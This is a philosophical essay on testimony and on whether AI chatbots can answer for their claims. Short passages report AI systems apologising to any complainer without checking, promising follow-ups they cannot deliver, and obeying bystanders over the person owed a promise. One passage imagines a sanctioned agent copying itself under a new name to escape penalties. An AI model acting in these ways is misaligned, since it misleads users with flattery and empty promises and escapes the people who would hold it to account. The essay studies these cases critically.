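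A speaker whose claim is challenged can support it with further claims or defer to someone who made the same claim earlier. Speakers who can do neither lose authority, and other people stop relying on what they say to justify anything. Because Brandom describes this as a practice of keeping track of who owes what to whom, rather than as something that happens in a speaker's mind, his account comes up in arguments about whether machines can assert things.

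Brandom's subject is what speakers do. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, asks why it should give a hearer any reason to believe them. Moran's answer builds on Paul Grice's analysis of what it is to mean something. Faulkner (2021), in *The presumption of assurance*, sets it out as three conditions. A speaker S tells a hearer A that p when:

1. S intends A to believe p.
2. S intends A's reason for believing p to be A's recognition of that first intention.
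3. S "presents himself as accountable for the truth of what he says".

The first two conditions come from Grice, and Moran saw that they are not enough. A speaker's wish to be believed gives the listener no reason to believe the claim, as when a car dealer wants customers to believe that the gearbox is sound. Under the third condition, the speaker also offers an assurance, something like a promise that the claim is true, and this is supposed to supply the missing reason.

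Moran thinks an assurance is a different kind of reason from evidence. A person can only give an assurance intentionally, but evidence can exist without anyone intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains the difference with a fingerprint in an ice cream shop, which is evidence that someone was there whether or not they meant to leave it. *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, a response to Moran, recalls his example of the film *Blow-Up*, in which a photographer discovers signs of a murder in pictures he took without noticing anything wrong.

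These accounts differ on how much speech carries this duty. Brandom's applies to assertion in general. Nickel explains why many philosophers treat assurance as narrower than assertion, using cases like that of a student who asserts an answer in an exam but doesn't expect the examiner to rely on it. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, likewise holds that telling, unlike mere assertion, gives a hearer a reason to believe by inviting trust. The student could still have to give reasons for the answer, so it seems a speaker can have a duty to justify a claim without inviting anyone to rely on it.

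Grice's conditions are also hard for hearers to meet, because hearers must recognise what a speaker intends them to recognise. Most children cannot think about other people's thoughts in this layered way until they are five or six, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, yet a three-year-old can learn from a parent that the stove is hot. This is a stronger objection to the definition than to buck-passing itself, because a parent who tells a toddler something false has still let the toddler down, whether or not the toddler can complain about it.

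### Who may refer the challenge back

A man in the queue overhears the pharmacist tell a customer that two drugs are safe to take together. He has the same two drugs at home, so he takes them together. When his wife asks how he knows it is safe, can he leave it to the pharmacist to justify the claim?

McMyler (2013), in *The epistemic significance of address*, says that the man in the queue cannot pass challenges back to the pharmacist, because only the people a speaker addresses may do that. McMyler acknowledges that nearly all epistemologists see no important difference between those people and anyone else who hears. His reasoning relies on a comparison with promises. Someone who overhears a promise may expect the promiser to keep it but has no standing to demand this. In the same way, the man may treat the pharmacist's answer as evidence, much as he might if he saw her take the two drugs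 herself, but he then has to defend the belief he forms from it himself.

Others think everyone who hears a claim has this right. Boyd reports that Elizabeth Fricker regards the right to believe what a speaker says as a public good, which the speaker cannot give to only some hearers. Krista Lawlor holds that a person who gives an assurance is accountable even to eavesdroppers, and presents this as a fact about how people ordinarily talk.

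Turri (2014), in *Assertion and Assurance*, tested Lawlor's claim on 83 people. They read about Sally, who privately tells Jeff, "NanoGenes is the best investment, I assure you," while Penelope eavesdrops from the next room. In one version Jeff invests in the company and loses his whole investment, and in the other Penelope does. Sixty per cent of those who read the first version said Jeff could blame Sally for being wrong, but only 15 per cent of those who read the second said Penelope could.

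The result favours McMyler over Lawlor, but only to a limited extent. On a scale from "definitely cannot" to "definitely can", the average answer about Jeff was almost exactly in the middle, so even the addressee's right to blame was far from obvious to these readers. Perhaps they thought that anyone who takes a tip about shares knows the risk. Turri also asked only about blame, not about referring challenges to Sally. Nickel's alternative explanation for why people deny eavesdroppers the right to refer challenges is that demanding reasons from someone who was not talking to you invades their privacy. Turri's story cannot separate privacy from address, because Penelope, whom Sally did not address, was also spying on her. A story in which Penelope sat openly at the same table would be a better test.

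McMyler's 2011 book restricts the right further, holding that a liar only pretends to take on responsibility, so someone who believes a lie has no right to refer challenges to the liar. Hinchman, in *Testimony, Trust, and Authority*, a review of the book, finds this implausible. Liars and honest speakers alike may be unable or unwilling to meet a challenge, but that does not excuse either from the obligation. Hinchman suggests that speakers acquire the duty by the act of telling, whatever they privately intend. This is surely the better view. If the pharmacist knew that the tablets were dangerous together and lied, the patient's brother would have more to ask her than if she had made an honest mistake.

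### Hearers who want evidence of reliability

Some philosophers, known as reductionists, hold that people are justified in believing a speaker only if they have good reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons cannot all come from what other people have said. Anti-reductionists hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have reason to doubt it. Reductionists commonly object that this seems to permit belief in any anonymous blogger who has not yet given cause for suspicion. Anti-reductionists reply that reductionism seems to set too high a standard for a tourist who gets directions from a stranger.

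Buck-passing seems at first to count against the reductionists. If the patient believes the pharmacist because she has weighed the evidence that the pharmacist is reliable, then the conclusion is her own and she should defend it. Similarly, someone who reads a thermometer can show it to anyone who doubts the temperature, but can't pass it the duty to justify the reading.

In a 2006 paper, Sanford Goldberg argued that reductionists can accept buck-passing too. According to Boyd, Goldberg traces the right to pass the buck to one rational being's reliance on another's authority in forming beliefs. Rational beings, unlike thermometers, have epistemic responsibilities, such as having good enough grounds for what they say, and people who rely on them are entitled to expect that they have met those responsibilities. This right doesn't depend on how the hearer came to be justified in believing the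 speaker. A patient who checks the pharmacist's registration and complaints record before asking her question meets the reductionist's standard, and the pharmacist still owes her a justification for the answer.

Goldberg's argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that buck-passing alone refutes reductionism. In *Epistemic buck-passing and the interpersonal view of testimony*, Baker and Clark (2017) distinguish a weaker notion of buck-passing from a stronger one, and reply that anti-reductionists can use the stronger one to support their position and answer Goldberg.

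When the patient tells her brother "Ask her", she might mean only that the pharmacist has more support for the claim than she does. Goldberg describes buck-passing in roughly this way, and it leaves the patient with something to defend, because her brother can still ask why she believed this pharmacist. But she might mean something stronger, that the pharmacist took responsibility for the claim by making it, so the patient doesn't have to defend separately her decision to believe it. A reductionist can easily accept the first meaning but would find the second much harder to accept, because reductionists think the patient's belief was justified only if she had an answer to her brother's further question.

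Ordinary practice does not clearly favour the stronger meaning. If the brother asked why she believed this pharmacist, "She's a pharmacist" would be a good answer and "She told me" would sound evasive, though few people would think the question worth asking.

### Answerability and truth

The main objection to assurance views is that a speaker's willingness to answer for a claim does not make the claim more likely to be true. Jennifer Lackey argued this in 2008 using the example of an eavesdropper. In the encyclopedia's version, a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn is listening without either of you knowing. She is as good as you are at judging what people say, she knows what you know about your friend, and neither you nor she has any reason for doubt. Your friend has assured only you, yet your belief seems no better supported than Evelyn's, which would mean that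 the assurance added no support.

One possible response, from Moran's account, is that a friend's honesty and knowledge can support a claim only once the friend has made it, and making a claim means presenting oneself as answerable for it. This explains why speech acts matter to testimony, but it gives you no advantage over Evelyn, who has heard the same claim from the same honest friend.

Another reply is that answerability makes speakers more careful. Someone who expects to be challenged will try to say only what they can justify, so their claims become more reliable, and hearers who understand this have an extra reason to believe them. Nickel calls this effect "dependence-responsiveness". It is plausible, and a hospital could measure it by comparing the error rates of pharmacists who sign their answers with those of pharmacists who do not. But the effect is ordinary evidence that a claim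 is true, so it gives Evelyn as much reason to believe the claim as it gives you. It also depends on speakers expecting to be challenged and caring about the consequences.

This can fail badly, as it did with Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean. In 2011 investigators found that he had based much of his work on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students who had no part in the fraud had believed him without making checks that would have exposed it. Nickel points out that they had respectable grounds for believing him, since he was highly trained, had published in refereed journals and had a reputation to lose. Nickel concludes that in science and other settings with high standards, people should rely less on a speaker's authority and do substantial checks of their own.

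Hinchman replies that assurance does give the addressee an advantage, because a speaker who assures someone takes responsibility for meeting that person's needs, not just for reporting what the speaker thinks. Nickel illustrates this with Henrik, who wonders whether some leftovers are still safe to eat. He learns from a device that accurately reads Serena's brain waves that she believes they are. This may not settle the question for him, because he could have stricter standards than Serena, perhaps after a recent bout of food poisoning. If Serena assures him that the food is fine, she can take his standards into account.

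The pharmacist did the same when she looked at the patient's record before she answered. She would have considered the patient's dose, kidneys and other medicines, but not those of the man in the queue, for whom the same words might be false. Here the addressee is better placed than the eavesdropper. The reply doesn't help much with the ice cream shop example, though, because the shop is open or closed whoever is asking. And the pharmacist protected the patient by taking her circumstances into account. If she had accepted responsibility in the same tone without opening the record, the patient would have been no better protected than the man in the queue.

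Faulkner instead adds trust to assurance. A liar also presents himself as accountable, so lies satisfy all three of Moran's conditions, and recognising those conditions cannot by itself make it reasonable to believe a speaker. A hearer who trusts the speaker also presumes that the speaker is sincere and has the knowledge to back the claim. For Faulkner, this presumption is part of trust, rather than a separate belief that the hearer must first support with evidence. The hearer thinks well enough of the speaker to presume that the speaker will care about being depended on, and expects the truth partly for that reason.

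This is a convincing description of how people take each other's word, but it leaves Lackey's problem unsolved, because the connection to the truth now depends on whether the presumption is correct. Faulkner compares a good case, in which the speaker knows the claim and stands behind it, with a bad case, in which the speaker is lying or ignorant. The hearer may be unable to tell the two cases apart and trusts equally in both.

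Hinchman, reviewing McMyler's book, finds the same difficulty there. Towards the end of the book, McMyler adds that the speaker must also be competent and reliable. Hinchman objects that this condition alone then connects the testimony to the truth. McMyler had defended the condition by comparing telling with commanding, where questions of competence also arise. But an officer with the rank to give an order can bind soldiers even if the order is foolish. A pharmacist's qualifications authorise her to advise patients, but if she is unreliable about heart drugs, they don't make her advice on those drugs worth believing.

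Lackey's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that taking responsibility can, by itself, give a hearer good reason to believe, but it doesn't undermine the hearer's right to pass the buck. A patient would still have a right to an explanation from the pharmacist if the pharmacist turned out to be wrong, which is when the patient would most want one. But a hospital cannot give patients true beliefs about their medicines merely by agreeing to take responsibility for errors.

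### When no single speaker stands behind a claim

In all these examples, there is someone to call. Boyd considers online cases, where a reader often has no particular speaker in mind. A baseball fan sees a post near the top of a social media feed saying that the Blue Jays beat the Royals last night. The fan does not recognise the account, but the post has many likes and comments, and the fan believes it. If a friend challenges the score, the fan is unlikely to name whoever wrote the post, and would more naturally hold up the phone or tell the friend to look at the site.

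Boyd argues that the community of users is part of the fan's reason for believing the score. Their likes made the post look credible and helped push it up the feed, where the fan would see it. So the fan can refer challenges to both the poster and the community, and can blame both if the score is wrong. Someone who deliberately spreads falsehoods is still chiefly to blame, however many people approve of the post. But Boyd holds that when endorsements supply most of the reason to believe a claim, most of the responsibility falls on the people who endorsed it.

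None of the earlier accounts explains this easily. Moran's assurance passes between a speaker and a hearer, but the fan does not care who the speaker is. Goldberg's responsibilities belong to a rational agent. Major League Baseball speaks as a single agent through its official account, but Boyd thinks that the people who happen to like a post have too little to do with one another to count as one.

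Boyd instead bases the rights on what people owe one another when they depend on each other for information. He compares this to a communal library, where neighbours lend and borrow books. Members can expect each other to return books on time and in good condition, and not to use the shelves to get rid of junk. Similarly, members of a forum about space exploration know that their votes affect what others believe, so they owe it to each other to endorse good information and challenge bad, whether or not they have thought about this obligation.

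This is a reasonable account of who deserves blame, which a crowd can share, but it works less well for the right to refer a challenge to someone, because somebody must have reasons to give. Suppose the patient had read on a forum for heart patients that her two drugs were safe together, in a post by an unknown member with 400 votes. On Boyd's account, if the post was wrong, she could complain to the member who wrote it and everyone who voted for it. But if her brother asked them how they knew, some might say they voted because the post sounded right, and others because it already had 300 votes. Perhaps none of them, including the member who wrote it, ever looked the drugs up.

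Boyd allows that standards vary between communities. In a forum where experts discuss difficult scientific questions, posters may need extensive data to support their claims, and other members may have to take great care to ensure those claims are true. If the patient had read her answer on a forum where pharmacists wrote under their own names and corrected each other's mistakes, her brother would again have had someone to ring about it.

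## Whether a machine can answer for what it says

When a pharmacist told the patient that the two drugs were safe together, her brother could ring the pharmacy to challenge the claim. If she had asked the hospital's chatbot instead, he could still have typed his challenge into it, and it might have cited a guideline or withdrawn the claim and apologised. Some philosophers think this would not count as answering for the claim, because a machine is not the kind of thing that can owe anyone an answer. Others think people could set up institutions in which a machine would owe one.

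### The testimony gap

The case against machines in Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, begins with something most writers on AI ethics accept, that nobody can properly hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. They add Brandom's view that a speaker who asserts something undertakes to justify it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To assert something is to act, and whoever asserts it must answer for it.
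2. Machines cannot answer for what they do.
3. Machines therefore cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. In itself, an output that nobody has asserted gives people no reason to believe or do anything.
5. A machine's outputs therefore justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

Sparrow and Flenady call this last step vouching. A person who vouches for an output takes on the duty to answer for it without having produced it.

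Sparrow and Flenady model the testimony gap on the "responsibility gap", which Andreas Matthias described in 2004. A responsibility gap opens when a machine causes harm but cannot be blamed, and the people who built or used it had too little control over it to deserve the blame. The testimony gap concerns a machine's claims, which are worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for the machine. Often nobody can fairly be asked to vouch, because nobody can verify the claims. Sparrow and Flenady think that the two gaps are often the same gap described in two ways. They argue that a weapon that chooses its own targets would be no more troubling than a program that lists targets for soldiers who then routinely attack them.

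People seldom notice the testimony gap because someone has usually vouched for a machine before they use it. On this view, the patient thinks she is relying on a chatbot when she is relying on the hospital that put it on its website. If her brother challenges the hospital, it has to explain why it thought the chatbot was reliable, because "the chatbot said so" is only an excuse.

Some people and organizations vouch for a machine willingly, such as a manufacturer or a regulator. Sparrow and Flenady worry more about people who are forced to. Suppose a hospital, so that it can use a chatbot, makes a pharmacist sign for 400 of its answers a day. She doesn't know how the chatbot arrived at them and has no time to check them. If an answer harms somebody, the hospital can blame her, even though she had no real chance to prevent the harm.

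A person can vouch for a machine without understanding how it works. It may be enough that someone whose judgement other experts respect has watched the machine over time and found it reliable. The community that relies on the machine decides who is qualified to vouch, and it can change its mind, much as judges revise precedents. This is why Sparrow and Flenady say that people can plaster over the gap but not close it.

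### A parrot that is right about red

The fourth step is the weakest, as an example of Brandom's shows. A parrot has been trained to reliably squawk "Rawk! That is red!" at red things. Brandom grants that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as they might from a photocell. But the listener can't use what the parrot says as a premise, because the parrot has made no claim. It doesn't understand that red things are coloured, or that they are not green. Sparrow and Flenady hold that AI outputs are like these squawks.

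If so, AI outputs can be good evidence. If a parrot is right 998 times in a thousand when it says "red", anyone who knows its record has a strong reason to expect something red, whether or not its trainer vouches for it. Sparrow and Flenady allow that people may watch a machine, conclude that its outputs track something, and form beliefs on that basis, but say that those people are responsible for doing so. The same is true of any instrument. Their account also stretches "vouching" to cover a patient who has read how the chatbot performed in tests and made up her own mind, which reduces their conclusion to little more than the claim that people must answer for their own beliefs.

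A narrower conclusion still holds. As with the thermometer, the patient can show her brother the chatbot's record, but she cannot make the chatbot responsible for justifying her belief.

The parrot is also a poor comparison for a modern chatbot. In a footnote, Sparrow and Flenady concede that ChatGPT could already report that red things are coloured and cannot also be green. They say it could not stop at a red light, or be responsible for failing to. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so only responsibility is left to separate the machine from a speaker. The comparison therefore depends on the second premise and cannot support it.

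### Speakers who cannot fully answer

Small children challenge the first premise. When a toddler is asked about her day and says "zoo!", her parents learn that she went to the zoo, although she can hardly answer for the claim. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) conclude that assertion comes in degrees. They call toddlers and advanced chatbots "proto-asserters", meaning that they have some of the features of full speakers, or have them only in part. Chatbots present some sentences as fact and others as fiction, and when challenged, they often defend, explain or retract what they said. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel disagree and hold that nothing can be a speech act "in part".

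If Williams and Bayne are right, the third step is too simple, because a machine could partly assert something. This doesn't help the brother much, since a partial speaker still needs someone else to take full responsibility for what it says. Parents answer for what their toddler says, if anyone does, and nobody would let a toddler settle whether two drugs are safe together.

Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, offer another middle position. They call a machine's output quasi-testimony if it feels like testimony to the user and people expect it to be true under a norm borrowed from human testimony. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, accept for the sake of argument that users can treat a chatbot's statements as if they were assertions. This is useful because it directs users' attention to the world. Even if nobody is making a claim, a user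 who reads "the museum shuts at five" as one can learn when the museum shuts.

Pretending that a chatbot has apologised teaches the user nothing comparable. In October 2024 a user told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its earlier answers had been wrong and had cost the user $130. Copilot said it was "really sorry" before asking what the answer had been about. Magnus and colleagues point out that chatbots tend to apologise to anyone who complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. A human apology acknowledges a particular wrong and commits the speaker to doing better, but Copilot apologised before it had any way to check whether there was a wrong to acknowledge. A machine may therefore be able to take a speaker's place in informing people, but not in answering to them for what it says.

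### Remorse, faces and filing cabinets

Sparrow and Flenady have their own reason for the second premise. They argue that we can hold someone responsible only if we can conceive of that person feeling remorse and deserving punishment, and of ourselves feeling remorse if we punished them unjustly. We understand these ideas through faces, voices and bodies. We look and listen to tell whether a wrongdoer feels remorse or is only irritated at the consequences. If someone claimed that a thing shaped like a filing cabinet felt remorse, nobody could tell whether the claim was true, whatever the cabinet did next.

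They call the detail of this view "properly controversial", and it conflicts with a long tradition that sees no necessary link between mental states and bodily expression. Their main argument doesn't depend on it and would work with any other reason for denying that machines can be responsible. People would still be needed to vouch, and forcing them to do so would still be unfair.

The reason given for the gap affects how long it will last. In support, Sparrow and Flenady quote Deborah Johnson, who says that computers can never be moral agents, and Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who report only a majority view about "present-day" systems. If the majority view is the only reason, better machines might close the gap. If responsibility needs an expressive body, better software will never close it, although a robot with a sufficiently expressive face conceivably might. That requirement is odd,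 because patients complain to hospitals, which have no faces either, though Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the people who work in hospitals do.

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whose work Williams and Bayne discuss, rely on sanctions instead of bodies. For them, a speaker can assert something only if listeners can sanction it for breaking the rules of assertion, which requires that:

- listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility;
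- the speaker is sensitive to their doing so;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the first condition, and some may meet the second, because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. Butlin and Viebahn think that current chatbots fail the third because they have no interests. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The complaints change how it works but do it no harm, and nobody would say that it had been punished. This is a better defence of the second premise than the filing cabinet, because it identifies interests as what chatbots lack and doesn't require a face. It also allows that a future machine with interests could meet the third condition.

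### The argument from commitment

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models are not morally responsible because they cannot bear commitments. An agent that can bear commitments must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, rather than thoughts that others read into it, and must be able to recognise its actions as its own. Keshet equates this kind of agency with the free will that matters for responsibility. In Keshet's view, language models lack it because they calculate how likely each possible next word is and pick one, sometimes at random, which can make a reply unpredictable but doesn't make the model its author.

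That last point is sound, so the fact that a chatbot gives different answers to the same prompt doesn't show that it chooses. Keshet's other claims are less secure. Keshet says that developers use sampling only after training, but reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Butlin and Viebahn cite, trains models on their own sampled answers. Keshet also describes models as capturing statistical patterns among words without any grasp of truth. But Williams and Bayne report an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two models that tracked whether statements were true. When they shifted that activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This makes it harder to conclude that a model has no beliefs just from how it picks words, though it doesn't prove that the models believed anything.

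Keshet's reply to functionalists is the weakest part of the argument. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role inside a system, whether the system is made of neurons or silicon. Keshet answers that matching inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists care about what happens between the inputs and the outputs, so this reply does not address their view. Keshet gives good reasons to doubt that current models are committed to what they say, but does not rule out that some system built this way could be.

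### Speaking on a company's behalf

If the chatbot can't answer for what it says, perhaps it speaks for someone who can. Philip Nickel proposed this in 2013, using the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. She makes the request, but her father is responsible for it. In the same way, the hospital would be telling the patient, through the chatbot, that her drugs are safe. Nickel held that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, "or with nobody at all".

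Williams and Bayne object that nobody at the hospital wrote the chatbot's reply to the patient or read it before she did, so it is hard to say whose assertion it was. By contrast, the father knew what his daughter would ask for, and somebody wrote the recorded message that tells passengers to mind the gap. Green and Michel have a clearer case, in which a police department lets an AI system issue traffic fines and endorses them all in advance. Williams and Bayne reply that in most conversations with general-purpose chatbots, nobody has endorsed the chatbot's statements in advance.

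Butlin and Viebahn raise the other objection, which is a dilemma. A proxy who only reads out a script asserts nothing, and chatbots seem to do more than that. But a proxy who is free to interpret the principal's views makes assertions about what the principal thinks, and so must have the understanding and answerability that chatbots were supposed to lack.

These are serious difficulties for a theory of what chatbots do when they produce sentences. They matter less to someone who wants to know who is responsible for what a chatbot says. A hospital can accept responsibility for whatever its chatbot tells patients, even without knowing in advance what that will be. A tribunal can also impose responsibility on an organisation that never volunteered for it, as one in Canada did when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger. Where nobody has accepted responsibility and nobody imposes it, no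 one answers for what the chatbot says, and users ought to know that.

Lackey's objection to assurance views also applies here. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) similarly argues that accepting responsibility for a machine's outputs does not supply the grounds for believing them.

### A debt the chatbot owes

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr thinks the proxy view fails for a different reason. Like McMyler, he holds that speakers owe the duties created by assertions and promises to the people they address, not to bystanders. He argues that conversations with chatbots are full of such duties and that the company behind the chatbot does not have them.

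Löhr's example is Alexa 2.0, an imaginary assistant that learns its owner's habits over about a year. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology, because Alexa was only passing on an order. If the owner instead asks Alexa to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food, Amazon can say that the device is working as advertised and is still learning, and its engineers can neither predict nor explain the lapse. Löhr concludes that Amazon is not responsible for it. He prefers to extend the notion of responsibility to include the chatbot. Otherwise, people have no words for what the chatbot did when it said "Ok, sure!"

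The argument understates Amazon's responsibility. Amazon chose to sell a device that would make such mistakes for a year, and a firm is still responsible for a trainee's errors even though trainees learn. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates no responsibility gaps and that responsibility is instead abundant. The cold dinner fits that description quite well, since the designers, the marketing department and perhaps the owner all had some part in it. The argument is even weaker for the hospital's chatbot, because it does not spend a year learning about the patient and the hospital can test it before she uses it.

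Löhr's claim about how people talk is better supported. Users do correct chatbots and expect the correction to hold for the rest of the conversation. They want a shared record of who said what, which depends partly on how well current models can keep track of it.

*Empty Commitments* (2026) examined how models respond to requests such as reminders and callbacks. When open-weight models had to infer that they could not follow up, 45.9 per cent of their replies failed, typically by promising something the model could not do. The failure rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4 per cent, although that model graded its own replies. A more capable model is evidently much less likely to make a promise it cannot keep.

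Knowing who a promise is owed to seems to be harder. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) placed models in a simulated workplace chat. If Ana has been promised a report, only Ana can release the model from the promise. Smaller models kept promises after the right person had released them, while larger ones dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models took a promise up again when a bystander told them to. Telling the models the rule corrected this deference to the wrong person, and an agent could keep a record of its own promises. The behaviour Löhr describes therefore looks achievable, but even an accurate record would not show that the agent can make good on its promises.

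### Arresting the ship

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that no test of a model's abilities could show that it answers for what it says. Fenoglio treats answerability as a position in a practice, which a speaker can hold only if it is open to challenge and sanction and bears the consequences when others stop accepting its claims. Other people have to confer this position, so a chatbot would not have it even if it reported its own inner states perfectly. At present, Fenoglio argues, people do all the correcting and bear all the responsibility. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a place in the practice.

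*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes perhaps the best recent case that institutions could hold a machine answerable for what it says. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers for practical reasons and can grant or impose separately. A society could make an AI agent liable to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

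Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. Ships can do great damage while their owners stay abroad or hide behind shell companies. Courts therefore let claimants sue the ship itself, and can seize and sell it to pay the claim if no owner comes forward. The researchers have in mind an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They argue that requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would not be enough, because sponsors die, disappear or plead that they could not have foreseen what the agent did.

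An agent would first need what Leibo and colleagues call an address, a stable identity to which people can attach obligations. It might have to register before trading and hold money in escrow for any damage it caused. A court could then take the money, cancel the registration or cut off the agent's access to computing power. The hardest problem is that a sanctioned agent might copy itself and start again under a new name, as directors sometimes close a company to shed its debts and open another. Leibo and colleagues suggest recording each agent's lineage and putting new agents from a sanctioned operator on probation.

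Making an AI system itself liable, with money held in escrow to cover losses, would work best for paying compensation. It would not give anyone a reason for the statement that caused the loss, just as arresting a ship does not explain why it hit the pier. The fund might even leave victims worse off. Leibo and colleagues compare it to the *peculium*, a sum that Roman slave owners set aside for a slave to trade with, which also capped what the owner could lose. A hospital whose chatbot had its own small fund might try to make an injured patient seek compensation from that fund instead of from the hospital. There is little reason to allow this, since the hospital is easy to find and able to pay.

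Critics of talk about trusting AI similarly fear that such talk will help companies shift responsibility onto their products. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, replies that if we can't speak of trusting machines, we can't speak of distrusting them either. A patient who can say only that she doesn't rely on the chatbot seems to be stating a preference. If she says she distrusts it, she implies that it ought to meet some standard and that somebody has let it fall short. Viehoff compares this to therapeutic trust, as when parents lend a teenager the car in the hope that the teenager will become more responsible, but here it is the chatbot's designers who are expected to improve.

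This is plausible, but it depends on designers noticing and caring, and Viehoff admits that the effects of such talk are hard to predict. It also works only while people still associate trust with obligation. If "trust" came to mean only Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, a company that heard its chatbot had lost the public's trust would learn only that people had started to check its answers.

### Blame or a working practice

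*No One to Blame* (2026) quotes Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires an actor to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The definition does not mention remorse. Leibo and colleagues could apply all of it to a machine, but Sparrow and Flenady would consider the process an empty routine unless the actor could be sorry for what it had done.

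Suppose the chatbot wrongly told the patient that her tablets were safe together. When her brother challenges it, it gives its reasons, finds the error and withdraws the claim. The next morning it makes the same false claim to another patient. A pharmacist who did that would be grossly negligent, but the chatbot may have kept no record of the first conversation. Today a correction carries over to later conversations only if someone at the hospital or the developer ensures that it does. So even on the less demanding view, those people, rather than the chatbot, answer for what it says.

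Suppose the chatbot did remember its error, never repeated it to anyone, and paid for the harm from funds it would rather have kept. Leibo and colleagues could say it had answered for its mistake, while Sparrow and Flenady could say it was a more elaborate version of the thermometer with a button. If the brother wants to know what went wrong and be sure the next patient will be safe, he has no obvious need for more. If his sister has died, he may also want to face someone who understands what they did to her, which a corrected record won't let him do.

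## Whether a tested record can stand in for a responsible speaker

A patient who cannot hold a chatbot to account might still believe its reply because the chatbot has nearly always been right before. Scientists could trust many of their instruments for the same reason. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that a good record is not enough for science. Scientists manage their dependence on each other by trusting people who can take responsibility for their work, and she thinks nobody can take proper responsibility for an opaque AI tool.

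### An instrument nobody understands

Koskinen starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which grew out of Hardwig's work on scientists who cannot check each other's contributions. The trust in this view is close to what Baier describes, and a colleague could betray it by faking data. Scientists do not trust blindly, because they expect colleagues to document their work so that other experts can check it later.

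Instruments fit into this picture as long as somebody understands them. A biologist who cannot explain how her microscope works trusts the engineers who designed it. Koskinen thinks this fails for opaque AI. She borrows Paul Humphreys's idea of essential opacity, which no amount of learning can remove because the steps are too many and too fast for any human to follow. If an image classifier is opaque in this way, its developers cannot follow it either, so the biologist has nobody to trust who understands it.

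Such a tool can fail in ways nobody expects. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, round, brightly coloured patch that makes image classifiers label almost any picture containing it as a toaster. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but might miss a subtler mistake. Koskinen also worries about value judgements, such as whether it is worse to miss a tumour or to raise a false alarm. A radiologist can defend her choice between those risks, but if the choice was settled by a classifier's training, there may be nobody who knows how.

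Her complaint applies only to claims that rest on the AI's output. A chemist who gets an idea for a new molecule from an opaque model and then tests it in the laboratory has justified the result without the model. The patient cannot run such a test, so the chatbot's reply is her only reason to think the tablets are safe together.

### What taking responsibility requires

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen asks too much of people who take responsibility for a tool, because she seems to require that they fully understand its internal workings. Peters thinks it is enough that they can design, monitor and control the tool so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Parents, for example, commonly have to pay for damage their three-year-old does, although they cannot follow what goes on in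 his brain. Scientists' minds are partly opaque even to themselves, so on Koskinen's standard no scientist could take responsibility for a conclusion. Peters adds that her standard gives developers an excuse for tools they chose to build and release.

The example of the child proves less than Peters needs. Parents can pay for a broken window without being able to vouch for the child's story of how it broke. Koskinen made a similar distinction in a rejoinder, writing that developers can be morally and even legally responsible for releasing an opaque tool and still be unable to take "informed epistemic responsibility" for its classifications. To take that kind of responsibility, somebody must be able to explain the criteria behind a particular classification when asked.

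The comparison with scientists' minds is a bigger problem for her. Peters gives a second reply in *Living with Uncertainty*, imagining a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The neuroradiologist defends her diagnosis by citing the amyloid plaques, her training on thousands of scans and her record of accuracy. Her colleagues would normally accept this, even though something else in the scan may have swayed her without her noticing. Software can now estimate which features of a scan mattered most to a classifier, and developers can test the estimate by masking those features and seeing whether the classifier gets worse. Peters concludes that trust and responsibility come in degrees. Reliability is only one requirement, alongside independent validation, continued monitoring and reasonably faithful explanations.

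This works well for the scan, because a second radiologist can look at the plaques and judge whether they support the diagnosis, however the first one reached it. It would do little for the patient, because if software highlighted the words in her question that most influenced the chatbot, a pharmacist could not tell from the highlighting whether the two drugs interact.

### Justifying a result without following the steps

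The main alternative to understanding how a machine works is to establish from outside that it works. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) developed this idea for computer simulations and called it computational reliabilism. It adapts Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If the machine made a good cup today, tomorrow's cup is likely to be good too. That does not follow if a bad machine made today's good cup by luck. In Durán and Formanek's version, a person is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if a reliable simulation led to that belief, even if nobody could follow the simulation's steps.

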